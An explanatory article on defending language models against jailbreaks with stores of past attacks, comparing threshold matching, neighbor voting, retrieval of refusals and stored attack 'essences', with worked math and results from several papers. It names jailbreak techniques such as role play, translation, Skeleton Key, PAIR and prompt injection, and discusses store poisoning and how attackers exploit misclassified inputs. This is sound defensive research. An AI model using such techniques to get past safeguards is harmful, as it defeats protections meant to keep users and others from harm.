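# Stored examples of past attacks as a defense for AI systems, and how they fail

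## What does it mean to defend a model with a store of past attacks?

An attack store is a collection of past attacks on AI systems, or of records made from those attacks, that a defense consults each time a new input arrives. It is one of several ways to keep large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from helping people do harm. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input written to get around that training. The target can also be an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or an email account, in which case a successful jailbreak can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

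Some wordings of a harmful request get past a model's safety training, so many operators add a guard, a separate component that decides whether an input may reach the model or agent it protects. In *SoK*, a survey of such defenses, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the guard as a function that outputs either allow or block. If the guard blocks an input, the user gets a stock refusal. A jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the guard allows the input and the model then produces something harmful.

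A guard that works well at release soon faces new attacks. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace a progression in *MEMBRANE* from simple prompt edits to automated search, in which software rewrites a request, observes how the target responds and tries again. This feedback steers an attacker toward whatever the defenses miss. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. By June 12 the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The bypass gave access only to routine defensive security work, which weaker models could also do. Still, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

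### Comparing texts by their numbers

Most attack stores compare embeddings rather than exact text, because changing one comma in an attack would defeat an exact match. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, produces to represent a text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a small encoder that turns every text into 384 numbers.

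The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows from the same starting point:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with a stored attack at (4, 3) and a new input at (3, 4). The top is 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. An input at (−3, 4) would score 0. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Many papers use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

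*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest guards that use stored attacks. The operator collects known attacks from public repositories, research datasets and exercises in which testers deliberately attack the system. An encoder embeds these attacks, and a database stores the embeddings. The same encoder then embeds each incoming prompt, and the guard flags the prompt if its similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold.

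Other guards also store benign inputs. An exemplar is a stored past input with its label, harmful or benign. A guard that uses k nearest neighbors (kNN) finds the k exemplars closest to a new input and uses their labels or distances to decide whether to block it. If k is 5 and four of the neighbors are labeled harmful, a guard that uses a simple majority vote blocks the input.

An input's closeness to a stored attack is only a proxy for whether it is an attack itself. A question about how to cheat at cards shares much of its vocabulary with one about how casinos catch cheats, so an encoder may well place them close together.

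### Stored examples or trained weights

The more common kind of guard is a trained classifier. Engineers collect labeled examples, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output mostly matches the labels. The classifier doesn't consult the examples after training. Whatever it retains about past attacks is stored in its weights, which change only with further training.

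A guard built on an attack store is nonparametric, a statistical term meaning that its capacity grows with the data instead of being fixed in advance. It keeps the stored examples and uses them in every decision. Similar older methods include antivirus programs that look for the signatures of known viruses, lists of hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abusive images, and case-based spam filters, which judge a new email by the labeled emails most like it. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a current example for language models, a guard that needs no training on attacks. The version that Ronchetti audited uses 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts.

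The contrast between the two designs is not absolute, because even a "training-free" defense can rely on trained models. Somebody had to train the encoder, for example. The Membrane guard of Choi and colleagues retrieves stored records, then uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to read them and reach the verdict. The two designs differ in where they keep knowledge of *particular past attacks*, and therefore in what an operator has to do to change it.

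Suppose a tester reports a new attack in which the guard lets through a forbidden request rewritten in classical Chinese. With an attack store, the operator embeds the reported prompt, labels it harmful and saves it, and the system can compare the very next input with it. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that building their whole bank of examples takes under 10 seconds. Membrane adds more steps before a record is saved. A language model decides whether to create, update or delete a record, or to change nothing. A separate component then writes the text of the record, and a fixed program rejects duplicates and malformed entries.

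With a trained classifier, the same report sets off a project. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give a timetable from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has automated most of the work and that handled this very technique in 2026:

- Staff spend about 2 hours confirming the attack and preparing a description with at least 30 examples.
- Language models write roughly 4,000 new training samples, harmful and benign, in about 5 hours.
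- Another 3 hours go to checking the samples and choosing which to keep.
- Training the guard takes about 6 hours on eight high-end chips.

That comes to 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs a corrective round of training, as it did for classical Chinese. Sangfor's staff took 40 to 90 hours to do the job by hand. The new version is deployed only if it handles the new threat well and is not much worse than before at handling any earlier one.

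Comparing ten seconds with 16 hours is unfair, though, because Sangfor's figure includes confirming the attack, generating variants of it and testing the result. A careful operator of a store would want to do some of that too, since an entry saved without any check may block harmless inputs near it.

Retraining can also change verdicts on inputs unrelated to the reported attack. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Further training can repair this kind of damage. For a different classifier on the same model, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the rules, followed by new training data, retraining and checks. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests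 diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

Stores can develop their own version of this problem when they grow while in use. A frozen store stays fixed during a test, while an online store keeps learning from the inputs it has just judged. When Choi and colleagues let Membrane learn online from an unfamiliar attack, it refused more benign requests by the end in 11 of 12 trials, although its overall score improved in nearly all of them.

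### New form and new content

Ming and colleagues sort the failures that reach Sangfor's guard into two types, and the distinction matters for anything that works by resemblance.

An attack has a new form when it asks for a known harm in an unfamiliar way. For example, a guard might block requests for insults aimed at a coworker, but the same request written as a seventeenth-century sonnet would not resemble any of its stored examples. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique, whatever harm they aim at, so sonnets asking for insults and sonnets asking for forged receipts would belong to the same family.

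New content means a request in ordinary wording about a harm the guard was never taught. For example, a user asks in plain words how to size their bets at baccarat. The operator forbids help with gambling, but the guard was given no examples about gambling, and nothing in the phrasing looks like an attack. According to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor mostly learns of such gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

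In Sangfor's figures, the two types led to different mistakes. Before its update for gambling, the guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. In role-play attacks, the attacker places a request inside a fictional scene. Before its update for these, the original version of the guard caught 97% of the harmful inputs but also blocked 67% of the benign ones, because it had come to treat the fictional scene itself as a sign of an attack. Two scenarios at one company do not establish a rule about form and content, but they show that a guard can fail on unfamiliar input either by missing attacks or by blocking benign requests.

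Ming and colleagues argue that a system has to encounter an attack before it can store it, and that stored attacks generalize weakly to variants. Their experiments don't include a guard that stores past attacks, so they haven't tested this argument. Their own method also starts from at least 30 examples of each new threat, so, like a store, it can't learn from an attack that nobody has noticed.

### Counting a guard's mistakes

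Since a guard can err in two directions, a single count of blocked attacks says little. Take an invented test with 1,000 inputs:

| | Blocked | Admitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful inputs that get through, here 20/100, or 20%. The false refusal rate is the share of benign inputs that the guard blocks, here 90/900, or 10%. Papers differ in what they count as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues count an attack only if it gets past the guard and the model gives a harmful answer. They call the share that gets past the guard the "pass guardrail rate". Choi and colleagues count harmful prompts that the model goes on to answer, so the guard's figure improves when the model itself refuses a prompt that the guard let through.

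Balanced F1 combines the two rates. It is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful inputs blocked and the share of benign inputs admitted:

$$\text{balanced F1}=\frac{2\times 0.80\times 0.90}{0.80+0.90}\approx 0.85$$

Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two values, so a guard cannot score well by blocking everything. In one test by Choi and colleagues, TrustAgent, a defense that gives an agent written safety rules, let through no harmful tasks but refused 81% of the benign ones. Its balanced F1 was 0.32.

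The Membrane paper calls this measure F1, so it is easy to confuse with the ordinary F1 that Ming and colleagues and many others report. Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of harmful inputs blocked, and precision, the share of blocked inputs that were harmful. Unlike balanced F1, it depends on the ratio of harmful to benign inputs in the test. In the table, recall is 80% but precision is 80/170, or 47%, which lowers ordinary F1 to 0.59. With 100 benign inputs instead of 900 and the same error rates, it would be 0.84.

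All these figures depend on a fixed threshold. Many guards compute a score for each input and block the input if its score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

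Ronchetti used this measure to show how much the defense depends on which examples are in the store. When the store held only short prompts, the part of kNNGuard that compares a language model's internal states scored 0.74 on short inputs from a test of harmful content. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it scored 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

### Five tests for a store

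A store's quick updates are an advantage, but they would be of little use if it stopped only copies of the attacks it already held. The most important test is therefore how well a store built from some attack families stops attacks from a family it lacks, and whether a classifier trained on the same examples does any better. A related test is whether the defense can distinguish a new attack from a harmless request by an unusual user, since either may be far from everything in the store. Another is how well the defense holds up over time, as attacks, users and the protected models change while old entries stay the same.

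Easy updating creates a risk of poisoning. If one new entry can change the guard's decisions at once, so can an entry planted by an attacker, either to let attacks through or to make the guard refuse harmless requests. The last test is auditability, meaning whether a person can trace a wrong decision to the entries behind it and correct them. False refusals count in all five tests, because a store can nearly always stop more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind.

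## How does a guard turn stored attacks into a decision?

After finding the stored attacks closest to a new input, a guard needs a way to decide whether to block it. Designers have mainly used three methods. The simplest is to block any input that is too similar to a stored attack. Another is to classify the input by a vote among the nearest stored examples, both harmful and benign. The third is to add similar past attacks, with refusals of them, to the protected model's prompt and leave the decision to the model.

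### Blocking above a threshold

In a threshold match, an input's score is its similarity to the closest of the n attacks in the store:

$$s(x)=\max_{i=1,\dots,n}\cos\big(e(x),e(a_i)\big)$$

Here e(x) is the embedding of the input x, and a₁ to aₙ are the stored attacks. The guard blocks x if s(x) is at least the threshold τ, and only the stored attack closest to x affects this decision.

Suppose a store contains attacks that ask for help cheating at cards, and eight inputs arrive with these invented scores:

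| Input | Label | Similarity to closest stored attack |
|---|---|---:|
| Reworded copy of a stored attack | harmful | 0.93 |
| Stored attack with a different game | harmful | 0.84 |
| Question about how casinos catch cheats | benign | 0.81 |
| Translation of a stored attack | harmful | 0.72 |
| Request for a short story set in a casino | benign | 0.66 |
| Attack that uses an unfamiliar technique | harmful | 0.48 |
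| Question about probability homework | benign | 0.20 |
| Request for a soup recipe | benign | 0.15 |

Different thresholds would give these error rates:

| Threshold | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 blocks one more attack and no harmless inputs, because the only input between those values is an attack. Lowering it further to 0.60 blocks the harmless short story and no more attacks. No threshold classifies every input correctly, because the harmless question about catching cheats scores higher than the translated attack. If each harmful input is paired with each harmless one, the harmful input scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Only a better encoder or a different store would raise the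 AUROC.

Choosing the threshold usually requires labeled examples of both harmful and benign inputs. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) proposes a method that needs only harmful ones. Its guard represents each query by how likely the protected model is to begin its answer with each of a chosen set of tokens. The guard then measures the query's average distance to its K nearest neighbors among stored harmful queries. The method leaves out benign queries because, according to the paper, they vary widely in this representation, while harmful ones form a tight cluster.

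To set the threshold, the guard repeatedly draws random samples from the stored queries' distances. It finds the distance that encloses a chosen share of each sample, such as 95%, and takes the median of the results. This roughly controls how many familiar attacks get through, but it doesn't limit false refusals, because the calculation uses no benign inputs.

A short attack can also hide in a long prompt, whose embedding then mostly reflects the harmless text. ActiveFence's *SPIRE* (2025) describes a commercial guard that stores fragments of attacks to address this. The guard is mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. One language model picks suspicious fragments out of known attacks, and a second rejects any that could easily appear in innocent text. In the company's example, the guard stores an order to reveal confidential data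 but not a bare order to ignore previous instructions, which is too ambiguous because it might appear in fiction or a lesson.

When a prompt arrives, SPIRE looks for exact copies of stored fragments. It then splits the prompt into chunks, embeds each chunk and finds the closest stored fragment. SPIRE flags the prompt if a chunk's similarity score is above an upper threshold, and treats a chunk as no match if its score is below a lower one. For scores in between, another model reads the chunk and the fragment together and decides whether they match.

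In ActiveFence's own tests, SPIRE caught every exact copy of a stored fragment inserted into a benign prompt, 81.7% of reworded fragments and 72.3% of translated ones. It flagged 0.5% of ordinary prompts. Every attack in these tests was a version of something in the store, so the results measure tolerance to rewording and are weak evidence of how well SPIRE catches new attacks. In a separate simulation, the company added fragments from one dataset's training portion to the store, and the share of attacks caught in the test portion rose from 17% to 60%. This large gain required no retraining, but 40% of the attacks still got through, even though the store had just received examples from the same source.

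Jaiswal and colleagues tested a plain threshold match against 74 elaborate jailbreaks on each of several small models. About 25–30% of the attacks still succeeded on the larger of these models. Having a judge model check each finished answer worked better. With this defense, no attacks succeeded against two of the models, and about 9.5% succeeded against the smallest Llama model. The judge has the advantage of working from what the model actually wrote, but this requires running a second model on every answer.

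Some guards use a threshold match only as a first filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) bases its score on the three most similar stored jailbreaks, which reduces the influence of any single entry. If a prompt doesn't match closely, the guard then compares it with written descriptions of attack strategies.

If a store holds only attacks, adding an entry can raise an input's highest similarity score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, new entries can therefore make the guard block more inputs but never fewer. If the guard wrongly refuses the question about catching cheats, the operator can delete the entry that caused the refusal or raise the threshold for everyone, but either change may let attacks through. If the store also holds benign examples, the operator can instead save the question with the label "benign".

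### Letting the neighbors vote

kNNGuard, the guard of Abdelfattah and colleagues, stores examples of both kinds. It also compares inputs by more than their sentence embeddings. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, a hidden state, for every token. In the models that kNNGuard uses, each token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so the state at the last token reflects the whole input. The idea is that a model's processing of a prompt may distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording.

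Ronchetti sets out the calculation in full. For each of the 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts in the bank, and later for each new input, the guard does the following:

1. It puts an instruction in front of the prompt that asks the model to classify it, with allowed inputs counting as "on-topic" and rejected ones as "off-topic".
2. It runs the model over the text once and saves the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers. The model doesn't write an answer.
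3. It standardizes every number in those states, subtracting the number's average over the bank and dividing by its standard deviation. This prevents a few entries with large values from dominating the comparison.
4. It scales each list to length 1, so that only direction matters.

At each layer, the guard finds the 13 bank prompts with the smallest cosine distance to the new input. They vote, and closer prompts count for more. If dᵢ is the distance to neighbor i and yᵢ is 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one, the score at layer ℓ is

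$$s_\ell(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

where both sums run over the 13 neighbors. The score is 0 if all of them are allowed prompts and 1 if all are rejected ones. Here is an invented vote with five neighbors instead of 13:

| Label of neighbor | Distance | Weight (1/distance) |
|---|---:|---:|
| rejected | 0.10 | 10 |
| allowed | 0.20 | 5 |
| allowed | 0.20 | 5 |
| rejected | 0.25 | 4 |
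| allowed | 0.50 | 2 |

The weights add up to 26, and the rejected prompts account for 14 of that, so the score is 14/26, or 0.54. A simple majority would have allowed this input by three votes to two, but the weighted vote slightly favors blocking it because the closest neighbor is a rejected prompt.

The nine layers don't count equally. For each layer, kNNGuard computes the Fisher ratio, which is the squared distance between the average allowed prompt and the average rejected prompt, divided by how widely the prompts scatter around their own averages. A high ratio means that the layer separates the two groups well. A standard formula called softmax then turns the ratios into weights that add up to 1:

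$$J_\ell=\frac{\text{squared distance between the groups}}{\text{scatter within the groups}},\qquad \alpha_\ell=\frac{e^{J_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{J_m}},\qquad s_{\text{act}}(x)=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, s_\ell(x)$$

Suppose there were only three layers, with scores of 0.54, 0.70 and 0.46 and Fisher ratios of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. Their weights would be about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the combined hidden-state score would be 0.60.

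Meanwhile, kNNGuard runs the same kind of vote on sentence embeddings from a separate small encoder. It then has two scores to reconcile, and it treats each score's distance from 0.5 as a measure of confidence. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the more confident score wins outright. Otherwise the guard averages the scores, weighting each by its confidence. In the example, the hidden-state score of 0.60 has a confidence of 0.10. An embedding score of 0.25 has a confidence of 0.25, so it wins and the final score is 0.25. An embedding score of 0.35 is only slightly more confident than the hidden-state score, so the guard blends them:

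$$\frac{0.10\times 0.60+0.15\times 0.35}{0.10+0.15}=0.45$$

The guard compares this final score with the operator's threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it would admit the input in both cases, although it would have blocked the input based on the hidden states alone.

Because the vote is a ratio, doubling every distance leaves the score unchanged. An input far from all 100 prompts can therefore score close to 0 or 1 if its nearest neighbors happen to share a label. A threshold match would admit such an input, but neither result shows that the guard has recognized it as safe or as an attack.

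Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains. Three were topical, meaning that the guard had to keep a coding or medical assistant on its subject, and three concerned general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. They compared it with two of Nvidia's trained classifiers:

| Guard | Average F1 | False refusal rate plus share of harmful inputs missed | Time per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
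| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 454.6 ms |

The F1 here is the ordinary kind. In the error column, a perfect guard would get 0% and a coin flip 100%.

kNNGuard's advantage in speed is clear. It was about 2.7 times as fast as the topical classifier and nearly 10 times as fast as the safety classifier. The F1 scores are harder to compare, because Abdelfattah and colleagues scored each rival only on the domains relevant to it. kNNGuard's F1 was 99.1% on coding instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. If the overall average counts the six domains equally, the other three come to only about 77%. That is slightly below the 79.2% of Safety Guard V2, whose average covers safety domains only. So the headline figure owes much to keeping assistants on topic, which is easier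 than stopping somebody who is trying to get past the guard. Abdelfattah and colleagues do report that kNNGuard had the most consistent balance between the two kinds of error in the security and safety domains, where other guards did well on one and badly on the other.

They also timed a larger bank. Processing 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes. Fine-tuning the same base model on the same prompts took 6.97 hours, about 60 times as long, even with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute.

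Ronchetti's tests on short inputs support using hidden states, at least for some tasks. When the task was to decide whether a passage supported an answer to a question, hidden-state voting scored an AUROC of more than 0.99 with two models, while sentence embeddings scored about 0.52, close to chance. Sentence embeddings can miss the fine difference between a supported answer and an unsupported one. On harmful content, the full guard scored only 0.81 and 0.75 with the same two models, and it did worse on long inputs.

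### Showing past attacks to the model

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Safety Context Retrieval. The protected model itself makes the decision, without a threshold or a vote, so the method isn't strictly a guard. Each entry in the store pairs a harmful request with a safe response.

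The algorithm has three parts:

1. **Fill the store.** Collect plainly worded harmful requests, have a reliably safe model refuse them, and save each request with its refusal.
2. **Add a new attack.** When somebody identifies an attack, take a batch of harmful requests and rewrite each one with that attack. Save the rewritten request together with a refusal of the *original* request.
3. **Answer a query.** Embed the query, find the K stored requests most similar to it, and put them and their refusals in the model's prompt ahead of the query. The model then answers.

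In the second part, the safe model only has to refuse a plain request, which most models already do reliably, rather than withstand the new attack. The store then pairs that refusal with the disguised version of the request. In the third part, the prompt includes an instruction to answer safely and presents the retrieved pairs as examples of what the model should not do.

Chen and colleagues began with 50,000 plain harmful requests and protected three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They treated three attacks as new discoveries and added 100 examples of each to the store. One translated requests into Marathi. Another, Skeleton Key, gets a model to treat its safety rules as relaxed. The third, ReNeLLM, rewords a request and nests it inside another task. For the four better-known attacks, the store had only the plain requests to offer.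 A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and these are the average attack success rates over the three models:

| Attack | Examples of it in the store | No defense | With retrieval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Translation | yes | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | yes | 53.4% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | yes | 58.3% | 9.7% |
| GCG-T (fixed text added to the request) | no | 34.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA (harmful sample answers come first) | no | 45.4% | 7.4% |
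| PAIR (software revises the request repeatedly) | no | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | no | 29.8% | 10.1% |

Retrieval helped against every attack, including attacks with no examples in the store. GCG-T leaves the harmful request in plain words, so the search may well have found similar requests among the original 50,000. PAIR, which rewrites the request, still succeeded almost half as often as it did without retrieval.

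In Chen and colleagues' detailed results, most of the benefit came from the first two examples in the prompt. The average attack success rate across Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM fell from 55.9% without a defense to 18.5% with two examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. These results are less favorable than Chen and colleagues' statement that four examples are enough to bring the average below 10%.

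The averages also hide large differences between models. Four examples cut Skeleton Key's success rate on Llama from 52% to 10.2%, but on Qwen only from 42.9% to 32.6%. With three examples, the attack succeeded 43.9% of the time on Qwen, slightly more often than with no defense.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues measured how often the four retrieved examples used the same attack as the query. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, this retrieval accuracy approached 100% once the store held 8 to 16 examples of the attack, even among 50,000 other entries. Accuracy was lower for translation because the store already contained some multilingual requests, which the search also returned. Skeleton Key still succeeded a fifth of the time with 100 examples in the store, so the main weak point is likely how the models used the examples rather than how well the search found them. Even so, choosing examples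 for each query helped much more against Skeleton Key than using a fixed set.

The method takes more memory and time than a threshold match or a vote. Chen and colleagues used an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, and total memory use nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes. Running a general-knowledge test took 81.4 seconds with four examples, up from 48.9. A smaller embedding model would presumably reduce both.

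The method had little effect on general ability. Average scores were unchanged on the knowledge test and fell from 70.3% to 69.1% on mathematics. On coding, Llama's score fell by 4.3 points while Qwen's rose by 11.6. However, none of these tests includes harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as the question about catching cheats. False refusals would be most likely on such requests, because the method puts several refusals in front of every query, whether or not it is an attack.

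### How often the nearest neighbor is wrong

Nearest-neighbor methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published it in 1967 for the simplest version, which gives each input the label of its single closest stored example. It compares that rule with the best possible one. Even the best rule makes some mistakes if harmful and benign inputs can have the same embedding, and its error rate is known as the Bayes error, R\*. With an unlimited store, the error rate R of the nearest-neighbor rule satisfies

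$$R^*\le R\le 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

If the best possible rule is wrong 5% of the time, the nearest-neighbor rule is wrong at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Cover and Hart's proof required some conditions on how the inputs are distributed. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the result holds without them.

Suppose that 95% of the inputs at some point in the embedding space are harmful. The best rule labels everything there harmful and is wrong 5% of the time. In an unlimited store, the nearest example lies almost exactly at the same point, so its label is like a second random draw with the same 95% chance of being harmful. The nearest-neighbor rule errs when the input is harmful and the neighbor benign, or the reverse, which happens 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. If the share of harmful inputs varies from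 point to point, the average error over the space can fall below the bound but not exceed it.

For a guard, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It describes the limit as the store grows without end, and real stores may be very far from that limit. Psaltis, Snapp and Venkatesh (1994), in *On the Finite Sample Performance of the Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, worked out how fast the error approaches its limit when the distributions are smooth. With m stored examples and n numbers in each embedding, the leading part of the excess error shrinks in proportion to

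$$m^{-2/n}$$

Halving it takes 2^(n/2) times as many examples. The store must double for n = 2 and grow 1,024-fold for n = 20. For embeddings of 384 numbers, the multiplier has 58 digits. Real texts probably vary along far fewer than 384 independent directions, so the multiplier is smaller in practice. Even so, the theorem gives little reason for confidence in a bank of 100 prompts.

The guarantee also concerns total error, which can be low even when a guard is useless. Suppose 1% of inputs are harmful and the embeddings carry no information about which ones. Each input's nearest neighbor is then harmful 1% of the time, whether or not the input itself is harmful. The guard misses 99% of the attacks, but its total error rate is only 1.98%, the most the bound allows.

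The most serious problem is the assumption that the stored examples and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. kNNGuard violates it even without an attacker, because half its bank consists of rejected prompts regardless of their share of real traffic. An attacker can also violate it deliberately. Suppose a guard is wrong about only 5% of ordinary inputs. Someone who finds a harmful request among that 5% can send it repeatedly, or send close variants, and the guard will be wrong nearly every time. The 9.5% in the example is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, so it doesn't apply to inputs an attacker has chosen because they work.

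Using more neighbors can help against small deliberate changes to an input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, found that the method can be inherently fragile when it uses few neighbors, but that its robustness approaches that of the best possible rule if the number of neighbors grows fast enough as the store grows. kNNGuard uses 13 neighbors, so one odd entry affects it less than it would if it used only one, but it doesn't meet the growth condition because the number is fixed.

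Using more neighbors can also mean that a store needs more examples of a new attack before the guard blocks it. Suppose an operator adds one example of a new attack to a bank like kNNGuard's, and a variant arrives at a distance of 0.05 from it. The new entry has a weight of 20. If the other 12 neighbors are allowed prompts at a distance of 0.4, each has a weight of 2.5, for a total of 30. The score is 20/50, or 0.40, so at a threshold of 0.5 this layer's vote would still be to admit the attack. With two such entries and 11 allowed neighbors, the score would be 40/67.5, or 0.59, and the vote would be to block it.

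## Should the store keep the attack itself or a lesson drawn from it?

Most of the guards described so far store attacks more or less as their authors wrote them. An attack's text combines the harm it asks for with the technique that disguises the request, and an embedding of the text reflects both. Suppose a store contains a prompt that asks the model to play a character without scruples and explain how to cheat at cards. A new attack then uses the same technique, with a similar character, to ask for forged receipts, while an honest user asks how casinos catch card cheats. If the encoder gives more weight to subject than to technique, the guard may block the honest question and let the attack through.

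How often this happens depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues' search rarely went wrong on Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, probably because each wraps every request in much the same text. A plain similarity search did worse in *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard for agents that stores written rules. About 78% of what the plain search returned was noise, compared with 26% for SafeHarbor's own search.

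A language model can read each attack and store a lesson from it instead of the raw text. The evidence so far favors lessons, if each one also covers what to allow and a capable model applies it.

### Storing the technique without the topic

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Essence-Driven Defense Framework (EDDF). An "essence" is a short, plain-language description of the techniques in a jailbreak. One example jailbreak asks for a drug recipe in the voice of an amoral character who ignores all rules and writes playfully. Its essence mentions the amoral character, the disregard for rules, the playful language and the use of a template for harmful content, but not the drug.

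Before deployment, a language model lists the techniques in each known jailbreak and combines them into an essence. A model then checks that the result isn't a refusal, that it matches the prompt, that it combines the techniques logically and that it describes a general pattern. An encoder embeds the essences for the store. When a query arrives, EDDF does the following:

1. A language model writes an essence for the query. For "How can I kill a Python process?", the essence is roughly a neutral technical question about ending a process.
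2. The guard compares this essence with the stored ones by cosine similarity.
3. If any similarity exceeds 0.5, the guard retrieves the five closest essences and the original jailbreaks behind them. A language model reads these along with the query, works out what the user really wants and decides whether that is harmful.
4. If no similarity exceeds 0.5, the guard classifies the query directly.

Xiang and colleagues tested EDDF with the model Qwen-Plus on the jailbreaks that had supplied the essences and on variants of those jailbreaks made with eight attack methods. The attack success rate was 5.8% on the originals and 5.7% on the variants, and the false refusal rate was 2.2%. The next-best defense on the variants, which prompts the model to analyze the user's intention before answering, let through 25.4% of them and refused 34.9% of the benign queries. As in ActiveFence's tests with reworded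 fragments, the store contained an entry closely related to every attack. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that EDDF can't defend against attacks whose essence is missing from its database.

They also removed parts of the system in turn, which gives a direct comparison between essences and raw prompts:

| Stored text | Text used for the search | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
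| Essence | Essence of the query | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Raw jailbreak | Essence of the query | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| Essence | Raw query | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| Raw jailbreak | Raw query | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| Essence, with no final judgment by a model | Essence of the query | 35.4% | 36.3% |

Replacing raw text with essences on both sides reduced both kinds of error by a wide margin. The last row shows why comparing essences isn't enough on its own. In that version, the guard blocked any query whose essence was close enough to a stored one. The benign test queries included ordinary requests in the same disguises as the attacks, such as role play or ciphers. An essence deliberately omits the subject, so it also omits most of what separates a harmful role play from a harmless one, and the final judgment restores that information.

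Two other results suggest caution about the headline figures, which come from the best settings that Xiang and colleagues tried. With three, seven or ten retrieved essences instead of five, or with a threshold of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7, the attack success rate was between 9% and 12%. Changing the model had a larger effect. With Llama 3.1 8B in place of Qwen-Plus, 25.9% of attacks succeeded and the guard refused 17.2% of benign queries. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 24.7% and 12.7%. Attack success with either model was more than four times as high as in the headline result, though the paper describes these increases as slight.

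### Storing a rule with its exception

All the essences in EDDF's store come from attacks. Membrane, the guard of Choi and colleagues, uses records called cells, which pair conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar benign one. The cell below is condensed from one of their examples. It came from a request for places to sell ivory illegally, which an attack program rewrote as a researcher's question in support of anti-poaching work. The guard let the rewritten version through.

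| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Persuasion: non-violent crimes |
| Attack strategy | Persuasion |
| Mechanism | Presents the request as academic research |
| Harm goal | Knowledge that would support illegal activity |
| Capability requested | Detailed information about illegal ivory sales |
| Surface cues | Claims of expertise, research framing, interest in weaknesses of law enforcement |
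| Conditions for blocking | Persuasive framing of a request for operational detail about illegal activity |
| Required evidence | That framing, together with a request about illegal distribution |
| Conditions for allowing | A request for places to see and photograph elephants legally |

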